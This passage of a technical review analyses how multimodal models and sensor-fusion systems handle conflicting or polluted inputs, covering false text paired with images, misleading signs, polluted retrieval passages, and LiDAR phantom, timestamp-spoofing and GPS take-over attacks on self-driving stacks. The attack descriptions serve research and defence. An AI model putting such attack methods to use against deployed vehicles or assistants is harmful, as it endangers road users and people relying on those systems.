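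Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason in writing before it answers, had mixed effects. It improved accuracy on intact inputs for eight of the ten models. ACE also improved for eight, but by less than a point on average across all ten. Gemini 2.0's abstention rate when every channel was replaced fell from 81% to 51%, but its ACE still improved from 21.1 to 19.5 because it also abstained less often in the other cases. Qwen3-Omni's reasoning version abstained more often in fully replaced cases, at 69% instead of 61%.

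Chain-of-thought prompting also made most models assign higher probabilities to wrong answers. Al Nazi and colleagues could measure the probability of the chosen answer for eight models. With this prompting, it was close to 100% for six of them, no matter how many channels were wrong.

### Are the human labels right?

The finding that models abstain too often depends on the labels for cases with two replaced channels, and those labels look odd. Each replacement is drawn independently at random from 26 other objects, so the two replaced channels show the same object in only one case in 26. In the other 96%, the three channels show three different objects. Yet the labels mark abstention as correct in only 0.4 to 3.9% of cases, depending on which two channels are replaced.

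Al Nazi and colleagues describe two labelling rules. In the main text, annotators count how many channels support each answer option and abstain if there is no clear winner. They abstain less often than one might expect, because a replaced channel usually supports none of the options. For example, if a question about a dog offers a dog, a clock, a tiger and a bell as answers, a video of rain and a text about a piano support none of them, so the sound of barking is enough to make the dog the clear winner. In the appendix, annotators answer if the channels consistently point to one object and abstain if they point to different ones.

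Because the draws are random, we can calculate how often each rule would lead to abstention. The calculation below assumes that each option fits only one object. It also assumes a loose reading of the appendix rule, under which two channels can outvote a third.

| Rule | Two replaced | All three replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the option with most support, abstain on a tie | 21% | 72% |
| Abstain unless at least two channels agree | 96% | 89% |
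| Abstain only if no original channel remains | 0% | 100% |
| Published labels | 0.4–3.9% | 98% |

The published labels come closest to the third rule, which neither passage states. Annotators could apply it only if they knew which object was the original. They may have been checking proposed labels, since the appendix reports their agreement on "label correctness", but this is a guess. The paper doesn't reconcile its two rules.

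With two channels replaced, only the answer options show which of the three objects the question is about, and another experiment suggests how much they help. When the two Qwen3-Omni models had to answer in their own words, accuracy with two replaced channels fell from about 66% to 6%, while accuracy on intact inputs fell only from about 90% to 66%.

Some of the apparent overcaution may therefore be reasonable. If the target for two replaced channels were 96%, the ACE would be 23.5 for Gemini 2.0 and 30.2 for Gemini 2.5, which would reverse their order.

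The labels also affect Al Nazi and colleagues' finding that sound lowers accuracy in seven of the ten models. They base this on each channel's Shapley value, which is how much it adds to accuracy on average over all combinations of channels. But the correct response differs between the cases they compare. A model should abstain when every channel is replaced, but answer from the sound when the original sound is restored. A model that abstains in both cases is right only in the first, so the sound appears to do harm. This probably explains much of Gemini 2.0's drop from 81.8% to 10.2% between these two conditions. The problem doesn't affect the results for a single replaced channel or the finding that models fail to abstain when all three channels are wrong.

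### Do models trust text more than images?

Earlier experiments with two sources also found a preference for text. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) used 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages. They paired each image in turn with a text that supports the right answer, one that supports a wrong answer and one that is irrelevant. GPT-4o wrote the first two for most tasks. The false text for a photograph of a pizza with green peppers describes broccoli. The prompt warned the model that the text might be wrong.

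To measure preference, they first asked each model to answer from the image alone and from the text alone, and kept only the questions on which these answers differed. The text preference ratio is

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{p_{\text{text}}}{p_{\text{text}} + p_{\text{image}}},$$

where $p_{\text{text}}$ is the share of cases in which the model, given both sources, repeats its text-only answer, and $p_{\text{image}}$ the share in which it repeats its image-only answer.

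The ten models all date from 2024. The table gives results for some of them on questions about everyday photographs.

| Model | Accuracy, image only | Accuracy, false text added | Text preference with false text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 82.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 67.6% |
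| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |

Deng and colleagues' phrase "blind faith in text" fits LLaVA-NeXT but not Claude Sonnet. Accuracy on images alone is a poor guide to this weakness, since Qwen2-VL-7B had the highest score without text but lost 35 points when the text was false. Its text preference ratio (TPR) was only 29%, but TPR ignores answers that match neither source, so it can miss harm caused by false text.

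The task also affected how often a model followed the false text. GPT-4o did so in 49% of conflicts about mathematical figures but in under 1% of those about the brand behind a web page. In the web-page task, the false text was a brand name inserted into the page's code, as a phishing site might do to avoid detection. This insertion cut Molmo-7B's accuracy from 87% to 41%.

Models tended to follow whichever source they answered from more confidently when given it alone. This resembles weighting sensors by their reliability, and it works well as long as confidence tracks accuracy. One model also followed the text more often when it came before the image, although the order has no bearing on which source is correct. An instruction to focus on the image raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with false text only from 28.7% to 34.3%. Further training on 1,000 examples, some with false or irrelevant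 text, raised it to 71.3% but lowered accuracy with correct text from 92.3% to 87.6%.

Deng and colleagues suspect that the preference arises because models train on far more pure text than images with text. They support this with a theorem that bounds the error on each kind of data. With $N$ text examples and $M$ mixed ones, the bound for mixed data contains the term $\frac{N}{N+M}\varepsilon$ and the bound for pure text contains $\frac{M}{N+M}\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the errors on the two kinds of data can differ. The first term is much larger when text examples far outnumber mixed ones. But the actual error can be lower than an upper bound, and a model that makes more errors on mixed data doesn't necessarily make them by favouring the text. The retraining result is better evidence that the training data matter.

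### Models that prefer the image

*How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) found the opposite preference in some models. The researchers paired images with false captions, such as a picture of a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked the model to report what either the image or the caption showed. They tested four models with about seven billion parameters each: InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 from 2023, LLaVA-OneVision from 2024 and Qwen2.5-VL from 2025.

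InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when asked about the caption, and often named the object in the image instead. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL sometimes named the caption's object when asked about the image, but only on some datasets.

The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest:

- Deng and colleagues asked only about the image. A model that can't ignore the image when asked for the text would do well on their test.
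- Their false texts were written to answer the question. The captions in the other study only named a class or a colour.
- The studies have no model in common.
- Image quality may matter. Qwen2.5-VL favoured the caption on the two CIFAR datasets, whose images measure only 32 by 32 pixels. If it was less sure of what those images showed, this fits the finding that models follow the source that makes them more confident.

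To look for the cause, Hua and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal values. On one dataset, the probes could recover both the object in the image and the object in the caption, and in the final layers they could tell almost perfectly whether the two matched. The models therefore had the information needed to detect the contradiction, even when they answered from the wrong source.

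The source that dominated a model's internal values predicted its answer. Hua and colleagues grouped these values into clusters and checked whether the clusters followed the image or the caption. The more closely they followed the requested source, the more accurate the model was, with a correlation of 0.94 across models, datasets and requests. In Qwen2.5-VL, they also found a single attention head, a small unit that moves information between parts of the input, that steers the answer towards the requested source. Multiplying its output by ten improved the answers to both kinds of request on nearly all the datasets. This suggests that part of the failure lies in selecting the right source rather than perceiving it.

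### Misleading signs in photographs

Evidence can also conflict within one image. *SIGNPOST-BENCH* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models estimate the coordinates where a photograph was taken. It uses 5,111 scenes with legible text and four edited versions of each. One version removes up to three pieces of text. The other three replace that text with text that fits the place, unrelated text or the name of a place on another continent. The wording was not optimised against any model, unlike in the attacks described earlier.

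An estimate that is $d$ kilometres off scores $e^{-0.005d}$, which is 1 for a perfect estimate and about 0.5 at 138 kilometres. The table gives scores averaged over 20 models and scaled to 100, and the change in average error compared with the version without the text.

| Text in the image | Score | Change in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.1 | – |
| Replaced with fitting text | 44.4 | −379 km |
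| Removed | 37.7 | 0 |
| Replaced with unrelated text | 30.7 | +959 km |
| Replaced with a distant place name | 29.9 | +1,577 km |

Unrelated text lowered the score almost as much as a false place name, probably because it also gave misleading evidence about the location. The instructions for generating it asked for a different language or script, and a sign in Thai is strong evidence that the place isn't in Michigan.

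Most models didn't simply accept the false place. In the third of scenes where a mapping service could locate the name, 6.5% to 20.1% of estimates fell within 50 kilometres of it. Compared with the version without text, estimates moved closer to the false place in 45% to 61% of scenes, depending on the model. The average shift was towards it for every model, so large jumps in a minority of scenes probably account for much of the effect.

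| Model | Year | Score, original text | Score, distant place name | Estimates near the false place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 47.0 | 28.1 | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 58.2 | 40.2 | 6.5% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 55.7 | 37.0 | 11.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 27.5 | 12.8 | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 51.1 | 34.5 | 11.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 64.0 | 44.4 | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 40.3 | 25.9 | 13.8% |

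These include the newest models in any study discussed here, though several developers have since released stronger ones. Newer models were not reliably more resistant. Gemini 3.1 Pro located more scenes correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its guesses also fell near the false location slightly more often. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5 on every measure in the table.

It is debatable how much of this is a mistake. Real street signs are almost always true, and removing the text made the models clearly worse, so models are right to give signs a lot of weight in ordinary photographs. The prompt also tells the model never to refuse. A navigation system that could ask for a second photograph would have a better option than trusting either source.

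Prompting models to check for conflicts didn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues had two older models report whether the text and the scene conflicted before estimating the location. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 14% of the conflicts and GPT-4o-mini detected 33%. A prompt that warned about misleading text raised Gemini's rate to 49% but lowered GPT-4o-mini's to 19%, and neither model improved at both detecting conflicts and estimating the location.

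### Retrieved documents that are wrong

In retrieval-augmented generation, a question-answering system searches for documents and passes them to the model with the question. A false document may contradict the other documents, an image or what the model learned in training. *Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, 2026) tests this with QIMG-7, a benchmark of 110 factual questions. Each question comes with five text passages and one image, in 16 combinations. The text is either clean or polluted, and the image is either clean or polluted in one of seven ways.

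| Source | Pollution | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Unambiguous | A plain fact, such as a year |
| Text | Conflicting | A key fact becomes its opposite |
| Text | Misleading | Selective framing supports a false conclusion |
| Text | Fabricated | Invented but plausible details |
| Image | Caption flip | Only the caption, which becomes false |
| Image | Entity swap | An image from another question takes its place |
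| Image | Semantic rewrite | An edit alters the scene or object |
| Image | Typography | A false claim appears as text in the picture |
| Image | Adversarial patch | A small pattern, optimised to suggest a false concept |
| Image | Blend | Parts of another image appear in it |
| Image | Style transfer | It takes on the style of another image |

The polluted evidence goes straight to the model, so the test doesn't cover whether a search would find it. A second model compares each answer with trusted evidence and scores it from 0 to 1. The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model.

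With clean text and a clean image, the system that used both sources scored 0.904. Polluting the text cut the score to 0.479, but with a polluted image instead, the system averaged 0.908. The questions are mostly answerable from text, and the image adds little even when it is correct, so this doesn't show that polluted images are harmless. The result could be very different on a task that requires reading a chart.

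Eletter and colleagues then compared ways of deciding what to trust. They generated three answers to each question: one from the model's memory, one from the text, and one from the text and image together. The scores below are averages over all image conditions.

| Method | Clean text | Polluted text |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 0.768 | 0.765 |
| Text | 0.920 | 0.430 |
| Text and image | 0.908 | 0.490 |
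| The answer most similar to the other two | 0.908 | 0.481 |
| TextTrust | 0.836 | 0.765 |
| Field-Selector | 0.881 | 0.751 |

Choosing the answer most similar to the other two fails because the three answers aren't independent. Two of them rely on the same polluted passages, so they tend to agree with each other and be chosen over the answer from the model's memory.

Field-Selector is the most accurate version of what Eletter and colleagues call source-aware trust resolution. It works in three steps:

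1. A model reads the question, the passages, the image's caption and other metadata (but not the image itself), and the three answers.
2. It rates the text as trustworthy, conflicting, weak or suspicious, and proposes which answer to use.
3. A fixed rule selects the answer from memory unless the text is trustworthy. Otherwise it follows the proposal.

Field-Selector chose the answer from memory 98.9% of the time when the text was polluted and 19.1% of the time when it was clean. In the remaining clean cases, it mostly used the text-only answer. The simpler TextTrust uses only the question and the passages, and it rejected every polluted set. Its average over clean and polluted text was only 1.5 points below Field-Selector's, a gap too small to be statistically reliable. Most of the benefit therefore comes from recognising bad text rather than from comparing text with images.

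The benchmark may make bad text unusually easy to recognise. A language model rewrote each of the five passages separately, adding at least two false facts and using a type of pollution assigned to that passage. The passages therefore probably contradict one another as well as the truth, which could help a model recognise them as unreliable. An attacker could remove that clue by planting the same false date in all five.

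Returning to an answer from memory is also different from abstaining. It works here because GPT-4o-mini can answer many of the questions without the sources. On questions about a company's private files, an answer from memory would often be a guess, and the scoring has no category for a justified refusal.

Field-Selector had mixed results with three other models. With GPT-4.1-mini (2025), it raised the score on polluted text from 0.504 to 0.709 but lowered the score on clean text by 0.019. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025), it raised the polluted-text score from 0.287 to 0.607 but lowered the clean-text score from 0.845 to 0.611. With Llama-3.2-11B-Vision (2024), it lowered the polluted-text score from 0.376 to 0.255. The method relies on the model's own judgement of the evidence, so it helps least where that judgement is poor.

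## Can agreement between sources be trusted as a safety check?

A model that handles contradictions badly can still be part of a safe system if another component catches the contradiction first. Some systems therefore include a consistency check, which compares the sources and raises an alarm, or changes the way the system fuses them, if they differ too much. The argument for such a check has three steps:

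1. A fault or attack affects one source and leaves the others intact.
2. The affected source therefore disagrees with the others.
3. The system can measure this disagreement and distinguish it from the normal differences between sensors.

If all three steps hold, agreement is good evidence that the data are sound, at least for the information the sources share. Only the camera records the colour of a traffic light, for example, so LiDAR data cannot reveal a false green light.

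### Measuring disagreement

Mohammed, Ibrahim and Omar (2025), in *FDSNet*, built a detector that uses a disagreement score to choose how it fuses its sources. It turns the data from each sensor into a map of features on a common grid, as seen from above. Let $f_m$ be the features from source $m$ in one grid cell, and $\mu$ their average over all $M$ sources. The disagreement in that cell is

$$d = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert f_m - \mu \rVert^2 ,$$

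and the average of $d$ over all cells is the score for the scene. If the score is below 0.5, the detector uses mid fusion and averages the features. Otherwise it switches to late fusion and averages the sensors' separate detections, weighted by confidence. Mohammed and colleagues chose the threshold after trying values between 0.3 and 0.7 on validation data.

On nuScenes, the reported gains over recent detectors are up to 3.0% in NDS and 2.6% in mAP on the validation scenes, and up to 2.1% and 1.6% on the test scenes. These comparisons are between complete detectors, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from switching or how reliably the score detects a fault.

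With only a camera and a LiDAR, $d$ is a quarter of the squared distance between their features. Because $d$ is the same whichever sensor is wrong, the system has to rely on the sensors' confidence to weight them. If the camera reports a false pedestrian with confidence 0.9 and the LiDAR finds nothing with confidence 0.3, the camera gets 75% of the weight.

Averaging over the scene also hides small disagreements. The grid covers 100 by 100 metres, so one square metre, roughly the space a pedestrian takes up, counts for a ten-thousandth of the score. The disagreement there would have to rise by 1,000 to raise the score by 0.1. Mohammed and colleagues see this smoothing as an advantage because isolated noise doesn't trigger a switch. In a safety check it is a weakness, because it can also hide a single false or missing pedestrian.

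Disagreement is easier to interpret when two sources measure the same physical quantity. *Ultra-Fusion* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates a vehicle's position from several sensors, including LiDAR, cameras, wheel sensors and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures acceleration and rotation. The system compares the movement reported by the wheels and the IMU, and gives the wheels less weight or none if the two differ. In a test without LiDAR, this check reduced the average position error by 1.56 metres, or 41%. Consistency checks are well suited to wheel slip because it affects one source and produces an error that another source can measure directly.

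### Two sensors that show the same false object

An attacker can defeat an agreement check by changing both sources in the same way. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) consider an attacker with two devices at the roadside or on an overpass. One device projects an infrared pattern that the camera records as an object, and the other injects false LiDAR signals that produce a matching cluster of points. The attacker has to estimate the calibration between the two sensors to make the image and the points line up. Both signals must also arrive within the same fusion cycle, which is about a tenth of a second for the LiDAR used in KITTI.

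Khan and Hasan simulated the attack's effect on the sensor data rather than carrying it out physically. They pasted a car or pedestrian into KITTI images and added matching LiDAR points 20 to 40 metres ahead of the vehicle. They counted an attack as successful if the detector reported an object of the right class in the intended place with confidence above 0.5.

This happened in 342 of 400 scenes, or 85.5%. The rate was 88% for vehicles and 83% for pedestrians. The successful phantoms had an average confidence of 0.75 for vehicles but only 0.56 for pedestrians, just above the threshold.

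Khan and Hasan report no test with the false points alone or the false image alone, so their experiment doesn't show that agreement between the sensors caused these detections. Their detector is based on PointPillars, a network for LiDAR data that Mohammed and colleagues use as their LiDAR encoder. Khan and Hasan describe a version that attaches image features to the LiDAR points, but the false points alone might have produced a similar success rate. The phantoms also came from real objects in KITTI, which a good detector should find. They assume in the simulation that the projection works whatever the lighting and surface, so 85.5% is not an estimate of how often a physical attack would succeed.

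Khan and Hasan didn't test a consistency check either, but the objection to relying on one doesn't depend on their success rate. A false object that looks the same to both sensors adds little or nothing to a disagreement score. An attacker who controls both sensors also exceeds control theory's limit on how many sensors can be corrupted.

Other evidence might still expose the phantom. A real pedestrian blocks the laser, so the LiDAR should record no points directly behind one. Khan and Hasan's formula adds the false points and keeps all the original ones, so a check for points behind solid objects might detect their phantoms. A physical attack might not leave those points if the false signal replaced the true reflection. The phantom would also have to move plausibly from frame to frame, which a test on separate scenes doesn't cover.

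Sources can also be wrong together without an attacker. Suppose two detectors each miss 4% of pedestrians. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same pedestrian, and so agree that nobody is there, in 0.16% of cases. If a quarter of each detector's misses come from fog that affects both, the figure rises to about 1.1%, seven times as high.

### Valid data from the wrong moment

Attacks on timing need no false objects, because every image and scan is genuine. The pipeline pairs an image and a scan whose timestamps, $t_C$ and $t_L$, are within the tolerance $\tau$. If $u_C$ and $u_L$ are the times when the sensors actually recorded them, the attack by Shahriar and colleagues creates pairs for which

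$$|t_C - t_L| \le \tau \quad\text{but}\quad |u_C - u_L| \gg 0 .$$

For example, if an attacker changed the timestamp of a scan taken at 0.50 seconds to 0.98, the pipeline would pair it with an image taken at 1.00 seconds. MultiCorrupt's frozen frames create similar mismatches at random.

The damage depends on the task and on which sensor is late. The table compares the MVXNet and tracking results mentioned earlier with those for a second detector, BEVFusion. It shows the loss for cars, in mAP for the detectors and in tracking accuracy for the tracker (MMF-JDT).

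| System | Camera late | LiDAR late | Both late |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, one frame | Almost none | 88.5% | About the same as LiDAR alone |
| BEVFusion, one frame | 7.4% | 65.6% | 89.2% |
| MMF-JDT, several frames | 73% (three frames) | Smaller than for the camera | 1.4% (five frames each); 60.5% (random delays) |

BEVFusion did worst when both streams were one frame late. The image and the scan came from the same moment and agreed with each other, but the scene had since changed, and car mAP fell from 88.8 to 9.6. nuScenes is labelled at two frames a second, so one frame may mean half a second here. A car travelling at 36 km/h covers 5 metres in that time, more than the 4 metres that nuScenes allows between a detection and the true position. This could explain why so few detections counted as correct.

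The tracker surprisingly lost only 1.4% under equal delays, even though its inputs were about half a second old. Equal delays kept events in order, which makes each car easier to follow, but a car that has to brake also needs current positions. Random delays disrupted the order, and the loss was much larger.

Shahriar and colleagues also used Autoware, open-source software for self-driving cars, to simulate the attack's effect on driving. The attacker joined the car's internal network, recorded LiDAR scans and resent them with new timestamps just before the genuine scans were due. In one run, the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on at an intersection. In another, it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. The researchers did not test the attack on a physical vehicle.

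These simulations are weak evidence about checks between cameras and LiDAR. The simulated car's only camera was for traffic lights, so it probably had no image of the truck to compare with the scans. The car had three LiDARs, but the attacker impersonated all of them, so agreement among them would not have been evidence of safety.

Shahriar and colleagues built a check for timing attacks that compares content instead of timestamps. It maps images and scans into a common feature space and measures the similarity between each of the last three images and each of the last three scans. A classifier trained only on normal data then flags unusual patterns in the nine similarities. Shahriar and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the check scores a random attacked example as more suspicious than a random normal one.

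| | KITTI | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attack | 0.968 | 0.985 |
| Random attack | 0.918 | 0.881 |

Random delays are harder to detect because some of the pairs still match by chance. Shahriar and colleagues attribute the high AUC for constant attacks to timestamps that stay frozen for long periods, which disturbs the match between images and scans. But the check can't detect a constant delay that is exactly the same in both streams, because each old image still matches its scan. That case requires an outside reference, such as a secure clock or the motion measured by an IMU. Shahriar and colleagues suggest both, along with cryptographic signatures for timestamps.

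### Delays without an attacker

Clocks and data links also cause delays by themselves, and a system can often correct these. Tian and colleagues estimate the time offset between the LiDAR and the IMU from the vehicle's rotation. The IMU measures the rate of rotation $\omega^I$ directly, and a comparison of successive LiDAR scans gives a second estimate, $\omega^L$. If one sensor's clock is late, the two curves have the same shape but are shifted in time. The system looks for the shift $\delta$ that gives the highest correlation $C$ between them:

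$$\hat{\delta} = \arg\max_{\delta}\; C\big(\lVert\omega^I(t)\rVert,\; \lVert\omega^L(t+\delta)\rVert\big).$$

The system then refines the estimate and accepts it only if there was enough movement, the match improved and several recent estimates agree. Once the value has been stable for long enough, the system stops updating it.

In a simulated outdoor sequence, Tian and colleagues shifted the IMU's timestamps by 100, 200 and 300 milliseconds in both directions. The position error stayed between 0.03 and 0.04 metres with the correction, but without it reached 0.47 metres at 200 milliseconds and 1.01 metres at 300. The four other systems they compared had errors of 3.4 to 8.8 metres even without an offset, so we can learn little from the comparison about how well those systems handle delay.

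This method could help against a simple attack. It estimates the offset from motion instead of trusting the timestamps, so it should also find a constant delay that an attacker adds to the LiDAR stream. But Tian and colleagues did not test an attacker, and an attacker has several ways around the method:

- An attack that begins after the system has stopped updating its estimate would go uncorrected.
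- With random delays, there is no single offset to find.
- If the LiDAR and the IMU are equally late, the offset between them is zero.
- On a straight road, the vehicle hardly rotates, so the curves contain little information about the offset.

Even a perfect estimate corrects only the timestamp of a LiDAR scan. A pedestrian who stepped into the road after the scan is still missing from it.

### Removing the parts that connect the sources

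The idea that fusion itself is a weak point is older than these attacks. Vishwamitra, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Measuring Robustness of Multimodal Learning*, called the fusion mechanism a key vulnerability of models that combine images and text. Their decoupling attack removes the parts of the input that connect the two sources:

1. Remove one part of the image or text at a time, and record which removals change the fused features.
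2. Try combinations of these parts, starting with the smallest, until the model gives a wrong answer.

They tested the attack on one model that answers questions about images and two that identify hateful memes. For comparison, they used a standard attack that makes small changes to nearly every pixel.

| Model and task | Decoupling: success | Decoupling: input changed | Pixel attack: success | Pixel attack: input changed |
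|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, image questions | 100% | 1.16% | 79.8% | 94.0% |
| Late Fusion, hateful memes | 97.3% | 16.9% | 59.1% | 99.9% |
| MMBT, hateful memes | 83.3% | 5.7% | 47.2% | 94.9% |

Vishwamitra and colleagues conclude that testing these models with ordinary attacks on one source overestimates their robustness. But the two attacks have different budgets. Decoupling removes a few parts completely, while the pixel attack changes almost everything slightly, so counting changed parts favours decoupling.

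A wrong answer also doesn't prove that fusion failed. If a question asks what a man is holding and the attack covers the object, the image may no longer contain the answer. Similarly, removing one word can make a hateful meme harmless. A tester could ask people to judge the altered inputs, then count only those for which the right answer is still clear.

Vishwamitra and colleagues first tried to defend MMBT by adding 247 attacked examples to its training data. The model learned to classify nearly all of these correctly but remained vulnerable to new ones.

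A consistency check is poorly suited to catching this attack, which removes evidence without necessarily creating a contradiction. An image with a small part missing can still match its caption. In memes, a clash between image and text may be what makes the message hateful, so a system that treated every clash as a fault would discard evidence it needs.

### Which cases a check has to be tested on

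A consistency check can detect a fault that changes information shared by the sources, affects them differently and exceeds their normal variation. A test that damages only one sensor at a time covers just the cases that favour the check. A fuller set of tests for a check that compares a camera with a LiDAR would include the following.

| Test case | Do the two sensors disagree? | Other evidence that might help |
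|---|---|---|
| A false object in one sensor | Yes, in a small area | A separate comparison for each object |
| The same false object in both | No | Its movement over time; points behind it |
| A real object that both miss in fog | No | Radar; a measurement of visibility |
| A constant delay in one stream | Yes, if the scene changes | Motion from the IMU |
| Random delays in one stream | Some of the time | Signed timestamps |
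| The same delay in both streams | No | A secure clock; motion from the IMU |
| A photograph of a person on a bus | Yes, although both sensors work | The flat shape in the LiDAR scan |

The test also needs undamaged recordings to show how often the check raises a false alarm. A system that fuses ten pairs a second processes 36,000 an hour. If the check wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it raises 36 false alarms an hour, which is far too many if the car brakes each time.

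The test should also include an attacker who knows the check. If $D$ is the disagreement score and $\tau_D$ the alarm threshold, this attacker solves

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x_1+\delta, x_2),\, y\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad D(x_1+\delta, x_2) < \tau_D .$$

The check then becomes one more limit on the attack, and the test measures how much harm an attacker can still do within that limit. An attacker can probably make a large change around one pedestrian without much affecting a score averaged over the whole scene, like the one in *FDSNet*. An attacker may also want the sensors to disagree. If the car brakes whenever they do, a false object in one sensor is enough to stop it.

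## Does a system recover after the corrupted input ends?

Most of the tests described so far score a system during a fault or attack. On the road, the harm may continue after fog clears, a camera restarts or an attacker drives away. A system that combines successive inputs still has some of the bad data in its memory, and a car may already have left its lane. A system recovers when its performance returns to the unperturbed level after the fault or attack ends.

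### Four measurements

A recovery test needs two runs of the same scene, one with a temporary fault and one without. Let $g_t$ be the gap in performance between the two runs at time $t$. The fault lasts from $t_0$ to $t_1$, and the tester keeps measuring until $t_2$.

| Measurement | Definition |
|---|---|
| Drop | The average gap $g_t$ between $t_0$ and $t_1$ |
| Time to return | The time from $t_1$ until the gap falls below a set tolerance and stays there |
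| Remaining damage | The gap at $t_2$ |
| Share that never return | The share of runs with a gap still above the tolerance at $t_2$ |

A run of the same scene without the fault is a better reference for recovery than performance before the fault, because the scene may get harder in the meantime. Recovery time also needs to be reported with the share of runs that never recover. If nine cars in ten return to their lane in under two seconds and the tenth crashes, the average time for the cars that returned is still under two seconds.

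A running average shows how memory affects these numbers. Suppose the true value is zero, and an estimate $m$ keeps 0.9 of its past at every step:

$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,x_t .$$

A fault then adds 10 to five successive readings $x_t$. At the end of the fault, the estimate is off by

$$10\,(1 - 0.9^5) \approx 4.1 .$$

Each correct reading after the fault ends removes a tenth of the remaining error. The error is 1.04 after 13 clean steps and 0.94 after 14, so the estimate takes 14 steps to come within 1 of the true value, almost three times as long as the fault lasted.

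| Share of the past kept | Error after 5 bad steps | Clean steps to come within 1 | Error after 50 bad steps | Clean steps to come within 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.7 | 4 | 10.0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 14 | 9.9 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.9 | 137 |

A longer memory reduces the error from a short fault but slows recovery from a long one. A tester who tried only five-step faults would prefer the estimate that keeps 0.99 of its previous value at each step, although it takes 137 steps to recover from a 50-step fault.

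All three estimates eventually recover because every correct reading pulls them back. A common safeguard, ignoring readings far from the current estimate, can prevent recovery. Suppose the estimate that keeps 0.9 of its past also ignores any reading more than 3 away from it. It then ignores the fault above completely, but an attacker who always reports a value 2.9 above the current estimate raises it by 0.29 per step, or 3.19 in 11 steps. When the attack stops, the correct readings are more than 3 away, so the estimate ignores them and never recovers.

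### How a false GPS signal takes over

In *Drift with Devil* (2020), Shen, Won and colleagues found a similar failure in Baidu Apollo, software for self-driving cars. Apollo estimates the car's position from GPS, an IMU and a LiDAR whose scans it matches to a map. The attacker follows the car and transmits false GPS signals, while the LiDAR stays intact.

Apollo combines these sources with a Kalman filter. For a single coordinate, let $x$ be the filter's estimate with variance $P$, and $z$ a new reading with variance $R$. The filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading:

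$$x \leftarrow x + \frac{P}{P+R}\,(z - x).$$

It treats the reading as an outlier if

$$\frac{(z-x)^2}{P+R} > 3.841,$$

which happens to about 5% of normal readings.

The LiDAR usually protects well against false GPS readings, since it supplies five positions a second and the GPS only one. If each LiDAR reading removes half of the error, only 3% is left when the next false GPS reading arrives. But if the filter gives the LiDAR so little weight that each reading removes only 5%, 77% of the error is left, and the next false reading adds to it. Once the error is large enough, the outlier test, a kind of consistency check, rejects the correct LiDAR positions, leaving nothing to counter the false GPS signal. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

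To find out how often this can happen, they searched for the most harmful sequence of ten false GPS readings at many points in a four-minute recording of real driving. In 76% of these ten-second windows, even the worst sequence couldn't shift the estimate by 0.9 metres, which is enough to take a car off a local road. In 14%, the shift exceeded 2 metres, and the error always grew exponentially. The error grew similarly when the filter received no LiDAR data, which supports the explanation.

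In a simulated recording without sensor noise, no sequence shifted the estimate by more than 8 centimetres. A test on clean simulated data would therefore have missed the weakness. Take-over was more common when the filter assigned high uncertainty to its own estimate or to the LiDAR position, although neither factor predicted it reliably (correlations of 0.42 and 0.44).

An attacker can't see these periods directly, so the team designed an attack that first probes for one and then increases the false shift rapidly. Within two minutes, the attack took the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts on each of six recordings, and into the oncoming lane in at least 91%. These figures are for the best attack settings. Settings the attacker could find in advance succeeded in 84% and 81% of attempts, respectively.

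The ten-second windows end during the attack, so they show the take-over but not what happens afterwards. The equations suggest the filter can recover eventually. While it discards every reading, its variance $P$ grows, and the outlier test accepts readings further from the estimate. If $P+R$ starts at 0.04 square metres and grows by 0.1 a second, a filter whose estimate is 2 metres off will accept correct readings again after about 10 seconds.

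By the time the corrupted input ends, the car will have moved, because its steering corrects an error that exists only in the estimate. If the estimated position shifts falsely to the right, the car steers left. The estimate could return to normal after the car has already left the road, so a recovery test has to score the vehicle's true position as well as the estimate.

### Memory can dampen a fault or prolong it

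Many neural networks for driving also combine new images with features from earlier ones. In *RoboBEV*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested 26 camera-based detectors on nuScenes images with eight types of corruption. Two of them, BEVerse and BEVFormer, were available with and without this memory. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Detector | Memory | Clean NDS | Share kept under corruption | NDS under corruption |
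|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVerse | No | 26.8 | 29.5% | 7.9 |
| BEVerse | Yes | 49.5 | 49.6% | 24.5 |
| BEVFormer | No | 41.3 | 69.3% | 28.6 |
| BEVFormer | Yes | 51.7 | 60.4% | 31.3 |

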